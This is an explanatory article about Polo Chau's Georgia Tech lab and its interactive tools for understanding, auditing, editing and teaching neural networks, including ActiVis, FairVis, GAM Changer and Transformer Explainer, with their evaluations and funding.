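# Polo Chau's research on making AI models understandable through interactive visualization

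## Polo Chau, his lab and what it means by human-centered AI

Duen Horng "Polo" Chau is a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech). He leads the Polo Club of Data Science, a research group that builds interactive visualizations of machine learning models. Many are web pages where visitors can change a model's input and watch what happens inside the model. This work is part of interpretability, the study of how to make a model's workings or decisions understandable. Chau also places it within the broader field of human-centered AI, by which he means AI work that combines human and machine strengths to produce safe, interpretable and trustworthy tools that people can use.

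Chau joined Georgia Tech in August 2012 and became a full professor in August 2024, according to his online CV. The Polo Club website lists enrollment in his data and visual analytics course as 35 students in spring 2013 and 1,284 in spring 2025.

### What a neural network is, and why it is hard to read

Most of the models the lab studies are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable settings. A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and produces other numbers, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". It computes these in stages called layers, and each layer after the first works on the output of an earlier one.

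A layer consists of many small units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the constant and f the "activation function". A common choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs of 0.8 and 0.3, weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0, the total is 1.3, so the neuron outputs 1.3. If the two weights are swapped, the total is −0.2, so the neuron outputs 0. The neuron's output for a given input is called its activation.

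Image networks usually slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the whole picture and compute the same kind of sum at every position. The result is a map of where the filter's pattern appears. Researchers call this map a channel, and they often mean a channel when they write "neuron" in a paper about image networks.

A training program sets a neural network's weights. It starts from random values, then repeatedly measures the network's error on labeled examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Nothing in this procedure favors weights that a person could understand. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), the lab's survey of its field, attributes the opacity to the number of parameters, which was in the millions for networks of that time, and to the many nonlinear transformations applied to the data. An engineer can print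 out every weight and activation and still understand little about the network, because the effect of any one weight depends on so many others.

High accuracy doesn't show that a model has learned the right features either. A network could learn to tell ships from cars by detecting water. It would score very well if every ship in the test photographs was at sea, but it would fail on ships in dry dock.

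Hohman and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed definition of interpretability. They cite the computer scientist Zachary Lipton for the point that an explanation can account for a prediction without revealing the mechanism behind it. They also cite Tim Miller, who complained that AI researchers mostly rely on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good, and ignore what psychologists and philosophers have found about how people explain things to each other. Because Chau's lab makes explanations for people, Miller's complaint implies that it has to test its tools on those people.

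### From large graphs to deep learning

Chau came to this subject from design. In a 2022 interview for Georgia Tech's *Faces of Research*, he said he had made posters and websites as a hobby in Hong Kong and discovered human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, near the end of his engineering degree. He took a master's in HCI at Carnegie Mellon University and stayed for a doctorate in machine learning.

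Chau's dissertation, *Data Mining Meets HCI* (2012), was about graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. He argued that data mining and HCI had little contact but needed each other. Data mining had automatic methods that could handle millions of nodes, while HCI used interaction and visualization to draw on human judgment but could handle only thousands.

His example is a fictional analyst called Jane, who studies a phone company's call records as a graph, with customers as nodes and calls as edges. Jane first draws the whole graph and gets a "hairball" with so much overlap that she can't tell where to begin. She then runs anomaly detection algorithms, which flag and rank a handful of unusual customers. To Jane the algorithms are black boxes that "only tell her 'what', but not 'why'", so she draws just the flagged customers and their neighbors. The first four have been calling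 one another heavily, a pattern she has rarely seen. The last one is at the center of a star of outgoing calls and looks like a telemarketer.

Chau summarized the division of labor between machine and person as "Machine for Attention Routing, Human for Interaction". The machine searches the data and suggests where to look, and the person explores, forms hypotheses and feeds preferences back. Apolo, a system from the thesis, applied this approach to networks of scientific articles. The user marked a few relevant articles, an algorithm spread that relevance along the citation links, and the screen showed only the highest-ranked neighbors. In a user study, participants found significantly more relevant articles with Apolo than with Google Scholar.

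Jane's complaint about the call graph applies almost unchanged to neural networks. An accurate classifier also gives an answer without the reason for it, and a drawing of all its connections is also too tangled to read. The lab's publications moved toward AI models from about 2016. By 2022 Chau was describing the group's vision to Georgia Tech as combining "what people and machines do best", for AI models as well as for large datasets. The move made guesses harder to check. Jane can check hers about the telemarketer by calling the number, but there is no equally simple way to confirm that a channel in an image network "really" detects dog faces, and a picture alone isn't enough evidence.

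### Interpretable, trustworthy and safe

Chau's 2024 talk slides, *Safe, Interpretable, Trustworthy Analytics*, open with "AI + HI" (HI is human intelligence) and divide his lab's work into three thrusts. Interpretable AI means scalable interactive tools that help people understand large, complex machine learning systems. Trustworthy AI means usable tools that let end users, including non-experts and specialists in other fields, audit and fix models. For safe AI, Chau mainly gives a reason for the work: AI now runs in safety-critical applications, so researchers should study threats and countermeasures.

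These definitions describe what the lab makes but don't set a standard that a model could pass or fail. Chau considers a model more trustworthy when its users can inspect and repair it. This is a weaker requirement than reliability, but a visualization lab can help meet it. The boundaries between categories are also loose. The slides list the browser-based teaching tools under trustworthy AI and Bluff, a tool for studying attacks on image networks, under interpretable AI. Chau's CV has a separate heading for AI education.

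The safe AI research is largely about security. The lab has devised attacks, such as a printed stop sign that an object detector misidentifies as a person, and defenses, such as compressing an image to remove an attacker's changes. More recently, the lab has studied how further training can weaken a language model's safety behavior.

### What the explanations are for, and who needs them

Four aims recur in the lab's papers: trust, debugging, education and accountability. Hohman and colleagues already gave the first three in their 2018 survey. They wrote that people visualize deep learning to understand how a model makes decisions, so that they can trust it; to debug and improve it; to choose among several trained models; and to teach the subject.

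Accountability became more prominent later. The survey lists biased models and ethical use as concerns, but it has no category for users whose job is to hold a model's makers accountable. Zijie Wang, one of Chau's students, aimed in a 2024 dissertation to make AI more accountable as well as more accessible and interpretable, according to Georgia Tech's *Thesis on Human-Centered AI Earns Honors from International Computing Organization* (2025). One of the dissertation's projects was a tool that shows rejected loan applicants what they would have to change to be approved.

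In their survey, Hohman and colleagues divide the audience for visualization tools into three overlapping groups by how much they know about deep learning. Model developers build and train networks for a living. Model users apply existing networks to their own problems and may know little about how those networks work internally. Non-experts typically have no prior knowledge of deep learning, and they include anyone who owns a device that uses AI. Hohman and colleagues found only a handful of published tools for developers, and few of those were widely used.

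Their catalog of methods, the how, has six entries:

- diagrams of a network's architecture as nodes and links
- scatter plots that squeeze high-dimensional data into two dimensions, so that similar items land close together
- line charts of quantities such as error over the course of training
- inspection of single examples
- interactive experiments, in which the user changes something and sees the effect
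- algorithms that compute either which parts of an input mattered or what pattern a neuron responds to

Most of the work they covered dealt with image networks. Their glossary explains convolutional, recurrent and generative adversarial networks but has no entry for the transformer, which was then a year old and is the design behind current language models. Their questions of why and for whom remain more relevant than their list of techniques.

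Those questions matter because no single explanation suits everyone. Suppose a hospital uses a network that labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "clear". Its developer notices that it fails on images from one portable scanner. She wants to compare the activations for those images with those for correctly labeled ones, layer by layer, to find where they start to differ. An auditor checking the same network for unfair treatment needs error rates by age, sex and hospital more than activations, with enough cases in each group to trust the numbers and a record that others can check. A student new to neural networks would get nothing from either display and needs to see one small image, one filter and the actual multiplication on the screen.

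A heatmap of the pixels that most influenced a diagnosis is probably the best-known kind of explanation. It would help the developer somewhat, but the auditor would learn nothing from it about groups of patients, and the student would not understand it.

### Who did the work

Chau's name usually comes last on the lab's papers, the customary place for the supervising professor. His doctoral students led most of the projects.

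Minsuk Kahng, in the lab from 2013 to 2019, led ActiVis, which engineers at Facebook used to inspect their models, and GAN Lab, a web page for experimenting with networks that generate data. Chau's CV and the lab's website still list Kahng at Google, but a 2026 paper at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, lists him at Yonsei University in Seoul. Fred Hohman (2016–2020) was first author of the survey and of Summit, a tool that maps what an image network has learned, and later went to Apple. Haekyu Park, now listed at Stripe, continued that line of work with NeuroCartography, which groups neurons that respond to similar concepts, and ConceptEvo, which follows concepts as they form during training. Nilaksh Das led much of the security research, co-led Bluff with Park, and took a job at Amazon Web Services.

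Wang (2019–2024) has the broadest record of the group. He led CNN Explainer, a tool for teaching people about image networks, and GAM Changer, which lets domain experts edit a model's behavior. By April 2025 he was a safety researcher at OpenAI.

The other four were still doctoral students in January 2026, when the Polo Club last updated its member list. Seongmin Lee led Diffusion Explainer, which explains how image generators turn text into pictures, and a survey connecting interpretation methods with the safety of language models. Benjamin Hoover works on associative memories, networks that store and recall patterns, and led the Energy Transformer, a transformer variant with fewer and more interpretable parameters. Alec Helbling led ConceptAttention, which shows where a given concept appears in a generated image. Aeree Cho, who joined as a master's student in 2024, led Transformer Explainer,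 a web page that explains how language models produce text.

### Partners and money

Companies take part in this work in four ways. A company's researchers may coauthor papers without the company funding the work. A company may also fund a defined project through a grant, make a gift, or deploy a finished tool that it may or may not have funded. The table lists the main cases. The sums and periods come from Chau's CV and cover whole project teams, not just his group.

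| Partner | Project | Kind of support | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (now Meta) | ActiVis | Joint research, deployed | None listed | Published 2018 |
| Google | GAN Lab | Joint research | None listed | Published 2019 |
| Google | Unspecified | Gifts | $60,000 and $75,000 | 2023 and 2025 |
| Microsoft | GAM Changer | Joint research, deployed | None listed | Published 2022 |
| Microsoft | Language models for societal good | Cloud computing credit | $300,000 | Feb–June 2021 |
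| Intel | Center for security analytics | Gift | $1.5 million | 2016–2019 |
| DARPA, with Intel | GARD, on defending AI against deception | Grant | $1.3 million (Georgia Tech's share) | 2020–2024 |
| Cisco | Auditing AI biases | Grant | $307,514 | 2020–2022 |
| Cisco | Monitoring AI training | Grant | $150,000 | 2022–2025 |
| NASA | Understanding networks through attribution | Grant | $235,000 | 2018–2020 |
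| IBM | Energy Transformer | Joint research | None listed | Published 2023 |
| NSF | Machine learning in security analytics | Grant | $1.2 million | 2017–2021 |
| NSF | Visualizing protein-folding models | Grant | $300,000 | 2025–2027 |

DARPA is the US military's research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main public funder of American computer science. The three security awards in the table total $4 million, while the four grants for interpreting or auditing models, two from Cisco and one each from NASA and the NSF, total just under $1 million. These totals are a rough guide at best to spending on each topic, because a grant often pays for students who work on several things. Still, sponsors have paid considerably more for protecting models than for explaining them, even though the lab became known for its work on explanation.

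ADP, a payroll and human resources company, gave Chau and two colleagues $250,000 for research in 2022 and 2023, and later adopted one of the lab's methods for filtering harmful text. Georgia Tech lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and NASA on its faculty page for Chau as among the organizations that have deployed his work, but doesn't specify which tools each one deployed.

In October 2019, Chau also became director of industry relations at Georgia Tech's data science institute and associate director of corporate relations at its machine learning center. He says both posts ended in July 2025, though the faculty page still listed them in August 2026. He also lists a 2025–2026 seat on the scientific advisory board of the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project that gives researchers access to the internals of large models.

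## Tools for finding and correcting a model's faults

People who find that a model makes mistakes can debug, audit or edit it. Debugging means finding out why the model makes a mistake, which gives a developer some idea of when to trust it. Auditing means checking which people the model makes mistakes about. It gives outsiders figures they can present to the model's makers, and it is hard to hold anyone accountable without them. Editing means changing the model by hand, without retraining it. If someone records the edit, others can see who changed the model's behavior and what reason they gave.

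Chau's lab has built ActiVis for debugging neural networks, FairVis for auditing classifiers, and GAM Changer for editing a simpler kind of model. All three depend on the premise that people judge a model better when they see more of it, and the evidence for this is mixed.

### Debugging by comparing activations

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) developed ActiVis over a year at Facebook, where they held design sessions with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists. Some participants checked their models with a collection of test cases with known answers, such as "Let's take a cab" for a model meant to detect when someone needs transport. Others preferred to look at groups of examples, such as all articles on one topic, because they learned little from a single example made up of thousands of numbers. ActiVis shows both individual examples and groups in one display.

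The user starts from the computation graph, a diagram of the model's operations and the data that pass between them. Clicking a data node opens a matrix of the activations at that point. Each column is a neuron, and each row is either a single input or a group the user has defined, such as every question containing the word "where". Darker cells mean stronger activation.

For a group of inputs, each cell shows a neuron's average output. If a neuron outputs 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 for the three questions in a group, the group's cell shows 0.6. A single input and a group of a million each take up one row, so the user can compare them side by side. Because averages hide variation, a scatter plot next to the matrix places individual inputs with similar activations close together.

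Kahng and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional user, Susan, whose network sorts questions into six categories by the kind of answer they need. It mislabels many questions about numbers as requests for descriptions. Susan notices that these questions often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" She adds two correctly labeled number questions and two mislabeled ones to the matrix, and their activation patterns look very different. She then defines a group of all questions that start with "What is" and sees no clear pattern in its row. She guesses that the network hasn't learned to distinguish the different intents behind this phrase, so she trains new versions that take longer runs of words into account.

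Part of Susan's reasoning is weak because she is examining the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its output. Two inputs with identical activations there would get identical scores, so the correct and the mislabeled questions had to differ in that layer whatever the cause. Earlier layers are more informative because the user can look for where the two sets of questions start to diverge. ActiVis can display several layers at once for this comparison. Even then, the matrix only suggests a hypothesis, which Susan has to test by retraining.

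Kahng and colleagues also watched three Facebook employees use ActiVis on their own text classifiers in one-hour sessions. One engineer learned from the graph how his model processed its input, then noticed that some words he had expected to matter barely activated the layer he was looking at. A data scientist found that texts with very different content sometimes produced similar activations, and that some neurons didn't respond at all. She suspected that different training settings would help and decided to change them. The third participant mainly valued being able to enter his own test cases. Kahng and colleagues don't report whether any of these models improved. They also didn't compare ActiVis with other tools, so the sessions can't show that it improved anyone's debugging.

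Facebook put ActiVis into service. Developers enabled it by adding three function calls to their code, and a link to ActiVis appeared when a model finished training. Chau's CV describes ActiVis as "deployed on Meta's ML platform used by 25% engineers". The 25% refers to engineers who used the platform, so the share who ever opened ActiVis could be much smaller.

### Auditing for gaps that averages hide

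Susan could define her group because the errors had a phrase in common. An auditor looking for unfair treatment often doesn't know which group to define, and checking one attribute at a time can miss the problem completely. Suppose a model makes predictions about 400 people, 100 in each of four groups, with these invented accuracies:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 70% | 90% | 80% |
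| Older | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All ages | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A model can err three times as often on younger men and older women as on everyone else, even though an auditor finds no gap between men and women or between younger and older people. Researchers call this intersectional bias.

*FairVis* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) cites the Gender Shades study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested commercial systems that classified gender from photographs. The systems were right about 90% of the time overall and almost always right for lighter-skinned men, but their accuracy for darker-skinned women was as low as 65%.

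Checking every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. If ten attributes have three values each, and an auditor can fix each one at a single value or leave it open, there are more than a million subgroups to check.

FairVis offers two ways through. Auditors who already have a suspicion can select attributes such as race and sex, and the program creates every subgroup that combines them. It draws a horizontal strip for each measure of performance, with one mark per subgroup and another for the overall average, so that outliers stand out. Auditors with no suspicion can turn to suggested subgroups. To produce these, a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the people in the data into clusters with similar attributes. FairVis then works out what the members of each cluster have in common by computing the entropy of each attribute:

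S = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the cluster with a given value, and the sum runs over all the values. If sex has two recorded values, its entropy is zero when everyone in a cluster is male and highest when half are. FairVis describes each cluster by its lowest-entropy attributes, and the auditor can sort the clusters to put those with the worst performance first.

FairVis groups similar people without using the model's errors, then checks how well the model does on each group. It could therefore miss a subgroup on which the model does poorly if the members are scattered over several clusters.

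Cabrera and colleagues demonstrate FairVis on data from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had rated as risky, was 43% for African-American men, against an average of about 29%. The news organization ProPublica had already reported a racial disparity in COMPAS. The subgroups FairVis suggested included a less familiar example, a cluster of 249 people, mostly white women charged with felonies, with a false positive rate of 39%.

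How to respond to such gaps depends partly on values. In the COMPAS data, almost 60% of the African-American men were rearrested within two years, compared with just over 40% of the white men. When groups differ in this way, several reasonable definitions of fairness conflict mathematically. A given risk score can correspond to the same chance of rearrest in both groups and still produce more false alarms in one. FairVis can display this conflict, but someone has to decide which kind of error matters most.

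Results for small subgroups are also less reliable. In a second demonstration, on predicting income, the search led to a subgroup of 44 women. In a group that size, a measured accuracy of about 70% would have a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 14 percentage points. And someone who looks through thousands of subgroups will find a few that do badly by chance. FairVis lets users hide small groups, which helps, but the results still need testing on new data.

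Both demonstrations are scenarios that Cabrera and colleagues wrote about an imaginary data scientist using FairVis. They left testing whether the suggested groups match those that users consider important for later work. *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) describes FairVis as a tool for practitioners who already understand where bias might emerge. That understates the value of the suggestions, which are meant for people who don't. But without a user study, it is hard to know whether the suggestions would help them much.

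### Editing a risk curve by hand

The imaginary data scientist finishes with an exported subgroup and no fix. GAM Changer goes a step further and lets people change the model, but only if it is a generalized additive model, or GAM. Such a model adds up a separate contribution from each input:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The x's are inputs such as age and temperature. E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of "yes". Each f is a curve that turns one input into a score, and b₀ is a constant. The function g converts the probability p to a scale on which scores can be added, usually the log odds, log(p/(1−p)).

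If b₀ = −2 and a hypothetical patient has an age score of 0.5 and a temperature score of 0.3, the total is −1.2, a risk of about 23%. If a doctor raises the age score to 0.7, the total becomes −1.0 and the risk about 27%. The temperature score doesn't change, because age isn't an input to that curve, so a person can edit one curve without affecting the others. In a neural network, changing a single weight can alter the inputs to every later layer.

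The separation isn't always complete, because some GAMs include terms that depend on two inputs at once. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) allowed ten such terms in each medical model they edited. If one of these terms involves age, editing the age curve leaves that part of age's effect unchanged.

The first two authors were interns at Microsoft Research, and two physicians from NYU Langone Health worked with them. One of the models, trained on data drawn from a set of 14,199 patients, predicts whether a patient will die of pneumonia. Its age curve rises from a score of −0.4 for patients in their twenties to 0.5 for those in their nineties, then suddenly falls after 100 to about the level of patients 30 years younger. The data may contain too few people of that age, or people who live that long may be unusually robust. The physicians had no solid evidence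 that centenarians were at lower risk, and feared that a hospital relying on the curve would deny them care.

To correct it, a researcher on a video call with a physician and two colleagues selected the part of the curve above age 100 and used a tool to set it level with the score for slightly younger patients. One panel immediately showed that accuracy on a sample of 5,000 patients had fallen by 0.0004. The edit affected 28 of them, and the model now wrongly classified two survivors as likely to die. Another panel showed that the 28 were disproportionately women, who on average live longer, compared with the other patients. The program saves each edit as a separate version with a note of the reasons, and the user can undo it later.

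The same model scored asthma as lowering the risk of death, probably because pneumonia patients with asthma get treatment sooner. The team set asthma's contribution to zero. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether this was right. The asthma pattern is real in the hospital records, so removing it will tend to lower accuracy on those records even if it makes admission decisions safer, and a bad edit would tend to lower accuracy too. Wang and colleagues treat accuracy as secondary and want to measure how edited models perform in actual use, starting with a model for sepsis in children that they planned to adapt for a large hospital.

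Edits can also depend on which kind of error the editor would rather make. In the sepsis model, a physician raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure readings because a false alarm seemed better than a missed case, even though the lowest readings were most likely measurement errors. Wang and colleagues note that they might make the opposite choice for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

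They then tested GAM Changer with seven data scientists recruited through the online issue board of a GAM software library. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media, and all had built GAMs for their jobs. Each spent about an hour editing a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan, following a list of suggested tasks and thinking aloud. On seven-point scales, they rated the tool an average of 6.14 for ease of use and 5.86 for ease of understanding, and all seven gave it a 7 for enjoyment. Because they had volunteered to try a GAM editor, they were probably inclined to like it. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the edits were correct.

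The participants disagreed about whether to change one curve, according to which applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since people without debts may have little experience with credit. Two of the five still raised the score, one of them because they thought a model shouldn't penalize people for having no debt. Another left the trend alone. A fourth was uncomfortable with raising the score and would have consulted finance experts first.

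An edit can therefore add the editor's mistake to the model. If centenarians do recover better from pneumonia, the edited age curve is worse than the original. One participant worried that anyone could "just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues concede that their safeguards may not prevent harmful bias or deliberate manipulation. Still, several participants already fixed odd curves in other ways, such as dropping inputs or retraining until the curves looked right. GAM Changer at least keeps a record of edits that an auditor can review.

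### Whether seeing inside a model justifies trust

Chau co-wrote the manifesto *The Role of Interactive Visualization in Fostering Trust in AI* (2021) with Beauxis-Aussalet, Behrisch and 13 others. They consider visualization crucial for human control over AI but unable to address every aspect of trust. They argue that trust isn't a technical problem, because it also depends on people's fears, past experience and social surroundings, and that people need to reconsider it as models and circumstances change. They also think a display that explains only part of a model, or only individual decisions, might create unjustified trust.

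A year earlier, Kaur, Nori and colleagues had found this happening among professionals, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They studied two tools, InterpretML and SHAP. InterpretML is the library that GAM Changer plugs into, and SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. Three of these researchers later worked on GAM Changer.

They first gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts income from census data, along with one of the two tools, and built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four people noticed anything wrong there. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants caught 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out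 of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw genuine charts, and the rest saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. Only 1.9% accurately described what the score axis on the charts of single inputs meant, and almost half did not understand it at all.

Trust is justified if it rises for sound models and falls for faulty ones. By that standard, the survey results were mixed. People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content of the charts did affect their judgment. But they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did, and they were no more likely to voice suspicions. About two-thirds of all respondents gave it a favorable deployment rating. Respondents with more machine learning experience read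 the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. GAM users also read their charts better than SHAP users, which somewhat supports the lab's choice of GAMs as the models to edit.

These findings apply to Chau's tools only with qualifications. Every participant had charts, so it is unclear whether people would have judged the model better or worse without them. Survey respondents could not explore the data themselves, as users of ActiVis or FairVis can. Most of the 11 data scientists barely knew the census data, whereas the physicians who edited the pneumonia model knew roughly what an age curve should look like, and that knowledge may matter more than the display. Even so, the over-trust doesn't seem limited to one experiment. Kaur and colleagues (2024) later cited several studies in which practitioners and lay users misused interpretability tools or trusted them too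 much.

*A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2021), which Chau co-authored, found that evaluations in the field lack structure and are hard to compare, and it offers a checklist for designing them. That description fits the lab's evaluations of these three tools well, since they consisted of three interviews at Facebook, two invented scenarios and seven sets of ratings. Better evidence would require a different kind of evaluation, such as a direct test that gives people a mix of sound and faulty models, lets only some of the people use the tool, and counts how often each group rejects the faulty ones.

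Much of the field still aims to increase trust in AI. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes dashboards that let experts watch a model at each step and intervene, and it lists building trust as a key challenge. The viewpoint article *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) argues that visualization must now also support skepticism, because some people already rely on AI too much and have little motivation to question it.

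One participant in Kaur and colleagues' study said that the charts encouraged quick judgments, even though every detail of them required slow thought. Kaur and colleagues recommend tools that make people deliberate. GAM Changer has one feature of this kind, which requires users to examine and confirm every edit before saving a model, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether this step catches mistakes.

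## Teaching how models work in a web browser

In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people with more experience judged more carefully, which is one reason to teach people how models work before asking them to judge one. Chau's lab has taught this since 2018 through free web pages, each about one kind of neural network.

These pages teach the parts of a kind of model and the arithmetic that connects them. They don't explain what a particular trained model has learned, which is stored in its weights. A single diagram would describe both a network trained on English novels and one of the same design trained on records of chess games.

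### GAN Lab and CNN Explainer

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into fake data, and the discriminator estimates how likely a sample is to be real. *GAN Lab* (Kahng, Thorat and colleagues, 2018) lets beginners train a GAN. The data are points on a plane instead of images, so users can watch the fake points drift toward the real ones. If users train only the generator, the fake points overshoot, because they move toward regions that the discriminator, which is no longer being updated, still rates as real.

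Training a model normally required a powerful server, which many simultaneous visitors would have overwhelmed. GAN Lab, built with Google researchers, does all the computing in each visitor's browser, so visitors don't have to install anything and extra visitors cost Chau's lab almost nothing.

CNN Explainer also uses a live model, and adds an overview from which users can click through to the mathematics. It covers convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process images by sliding filters across them. The user first sees every channel as a small heatmap. Clicking on a heatmap shows the filter sliding over its inputs, and clicking again shows the multiplication with the actual numbers. The network sorts pictures into ten classes, such as koala and espresso, and users can upload their own.

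The early evidence comes from observing small groups of students. *How Does Visualization Help People Learn Deep Learning?* (Kahng and Chau) reports on six people using GAN Lab, five of them doctoral students who had already taken a deep learning course. Their average ratings of how well it helped them understand various aspects of GANs ranged from 5.5 to 6.5 on seven-point scales. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) reports on observations of 16 students, 14 of them graduate students. Nine praised the transitions between the overview and the details. Neither study tested what participants had learned or compared the tool with another way of learning.

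The less experienced participants in both studies wanted more guidance. Some CNN Explainer users also wanted explanations that the arithmetic didn't provide. One said he knew how to compute the network's layers but not "why we compute them". Another uploaded a photo of himself, which the network labeled espresso, and began tracing the activations backward to find the reason. CNN Explainer could show him every multiplication behind the label, but not what pattern each channel had learned to detect.

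Kahng and Chau also analyzed 20 weeks of GAN Lab's usage logs from 2019. In that time 6,828 visitors clicked on something, and 1,239 of them (18%) clicked at least 25 times. Among these active users, 88% trained a model on a different ready-made dataset and 56% drew their own dataset. Only 22% trained one network while holding the other fixed, although that is probably the clearest way to see how the two interact. Kahng and Chau suggest that beginners find data more familiar than a model's settings.

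### How a sentence becomes a prediction

Transformer Explainer, released by the lab in 2024, applies the same design to the transformer. The page runs the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It draws the model as a stream flowing from left to right, from the user's text to a list of possible next words (Cho, Kim and colleagues, *Transformer Explainer*, 2026).

If the user types "Data visualization empowers", the model first splits the text into four tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "Data", " visualization", " em" and "powers". The tokens appear at the left edge of the screen, and any change to the text changes everything to their right.

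Each token has an ID number, which the model uses to look up an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that it learned in training. The model adds a second list that depends on the token's position, because otherwise "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would start out as the same collection of numbers. Clicking on this stage shows the token's ID and position, with the lists drawn as strips of color. Users can see from the strips that a token has become a long list of numbers, but they can't tell what the numbers mean.

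The next stage is attention, through which tokens draw information from one another. The model multiplies each token's list by three learned grids of weights to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes what information would be useful at this position, the key describes what a token has to offer, and the value is the information itself. To work out how much token i should draw from token j, the model computes a score:

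score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Here qᵢ is the query of token i and kⱼ is the key of token j, both lists of d numbers. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Dividing by the square root of d keeps the scores from growing too large. A mask then removes the scores for later tokens, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier ones. The softmax function turns the remaining scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

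Suppose the weights for "powers" are 0.1 for "Data", 0.5 for " visualization", 0.3 for " em" and 0.1 for "powers" itself. The result for "powers" is then a mixture of the four values in those proportions.

On the screen, blue queries and red keys flow into a purple grid of scores. An animation takes the grid through the calculation, and hovering over a cell shows its number. GPT-2 runs this calculation in 12 attention heads at once, each with its own learned weights, and repeats it in 12 successive blocks. The page shows one head at a time, and the user can switch between all 144. It doesn't explain what any head is for, which a participant in the lab's later study wanted to know: "Do some heads agree on key words, or do they specialize".

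After attention, each token's list passes through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network made of ordinary neurons. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies an activation function and shrinks the result back to 768. Unlike attention, which moves information between tokens, the MLP works on each token separately. The user can watch the multiplication but can't adjust it.

After the last block, the model uses the list for the final token, "powers", to compute a raw score called a logit for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the user sees the candidates ranked from most to least likely. The model picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Clicking "Generate" again repeats the process with five tokens instead of four.

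### What the temperature control changes

The user can adjust this last step with a slider for temperature, a number T by which the model divides every logit before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

The z's are the logits, pᵢ is the probability of token i, and the sum runs over all the candidates. If only three tokens were possible, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be:

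| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Dividing the logits by 0.5 doubles the gaps between them, so the most likely token is chosen more often. Dividing by 2 halves the gaps and gives less likely tokens a better chance, but in both cases the tokens keep the same ranking from most to least likely.

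Two other settings limit which tokens the model can pick. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. With k = 2 and a temperature of 1, the third token drops out and the other two have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. With p = 0.4, the first token alone is enough, so the model always picks it.

The temperature slider only changes how often the model picks tokens it scored as less likely. For a given input, the model computes the same logits at any temperature. High temperatures can produce more surprising text, and people often describe temperature as a "creativity" setting.

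### Testing the tool against a blog and a video

Cho and colleagues first had 145 people try both an earlier version of the page and a static blog post. Of the participants, 74% preferred the page, but some found it hard to get started, so the team added a step-by-step guided tour.

For the main study, the team recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to want to learn how AI generates text and to rate their familiarity with generative AI no higher than "Aware but don't understand", the third of five levels. The team randomly assigned each person to study Transformer Explainer, Jay Alammar's illustrated blog post about GPT-2 or a video series by the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown, after removing irrelevant material from the blog post and the videos. Participants had up to 45 minutes to study, then took a seven-question multiple-choice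 quiz without notes and completed a set of ratings.

The team excluded 38 of the 128 people because they had rushed, barely used their material or failed simple questions about it. That left 90 people, 30 in each group. The table compares Transformer Explainer with the other two materials. The p-value is the probability of seeing an advantage at least as large as the one observed if there were no real advantage.

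| Measure | Against the blog | Against the video |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz accuracy | Higher (p = 0.021) | Higher (p = 0.021) |
| Self-rated understanding | Higher (p = 0.006) | Comparable |
| Overall learning experience | Higher (p = 0.026) | Higher (p = 0.033) |
| Mental demand | Lower (p = 0.044) | Comparable |
| Confidence in explaining the basics | No significant difference reported | Higher (p = 0.047) |

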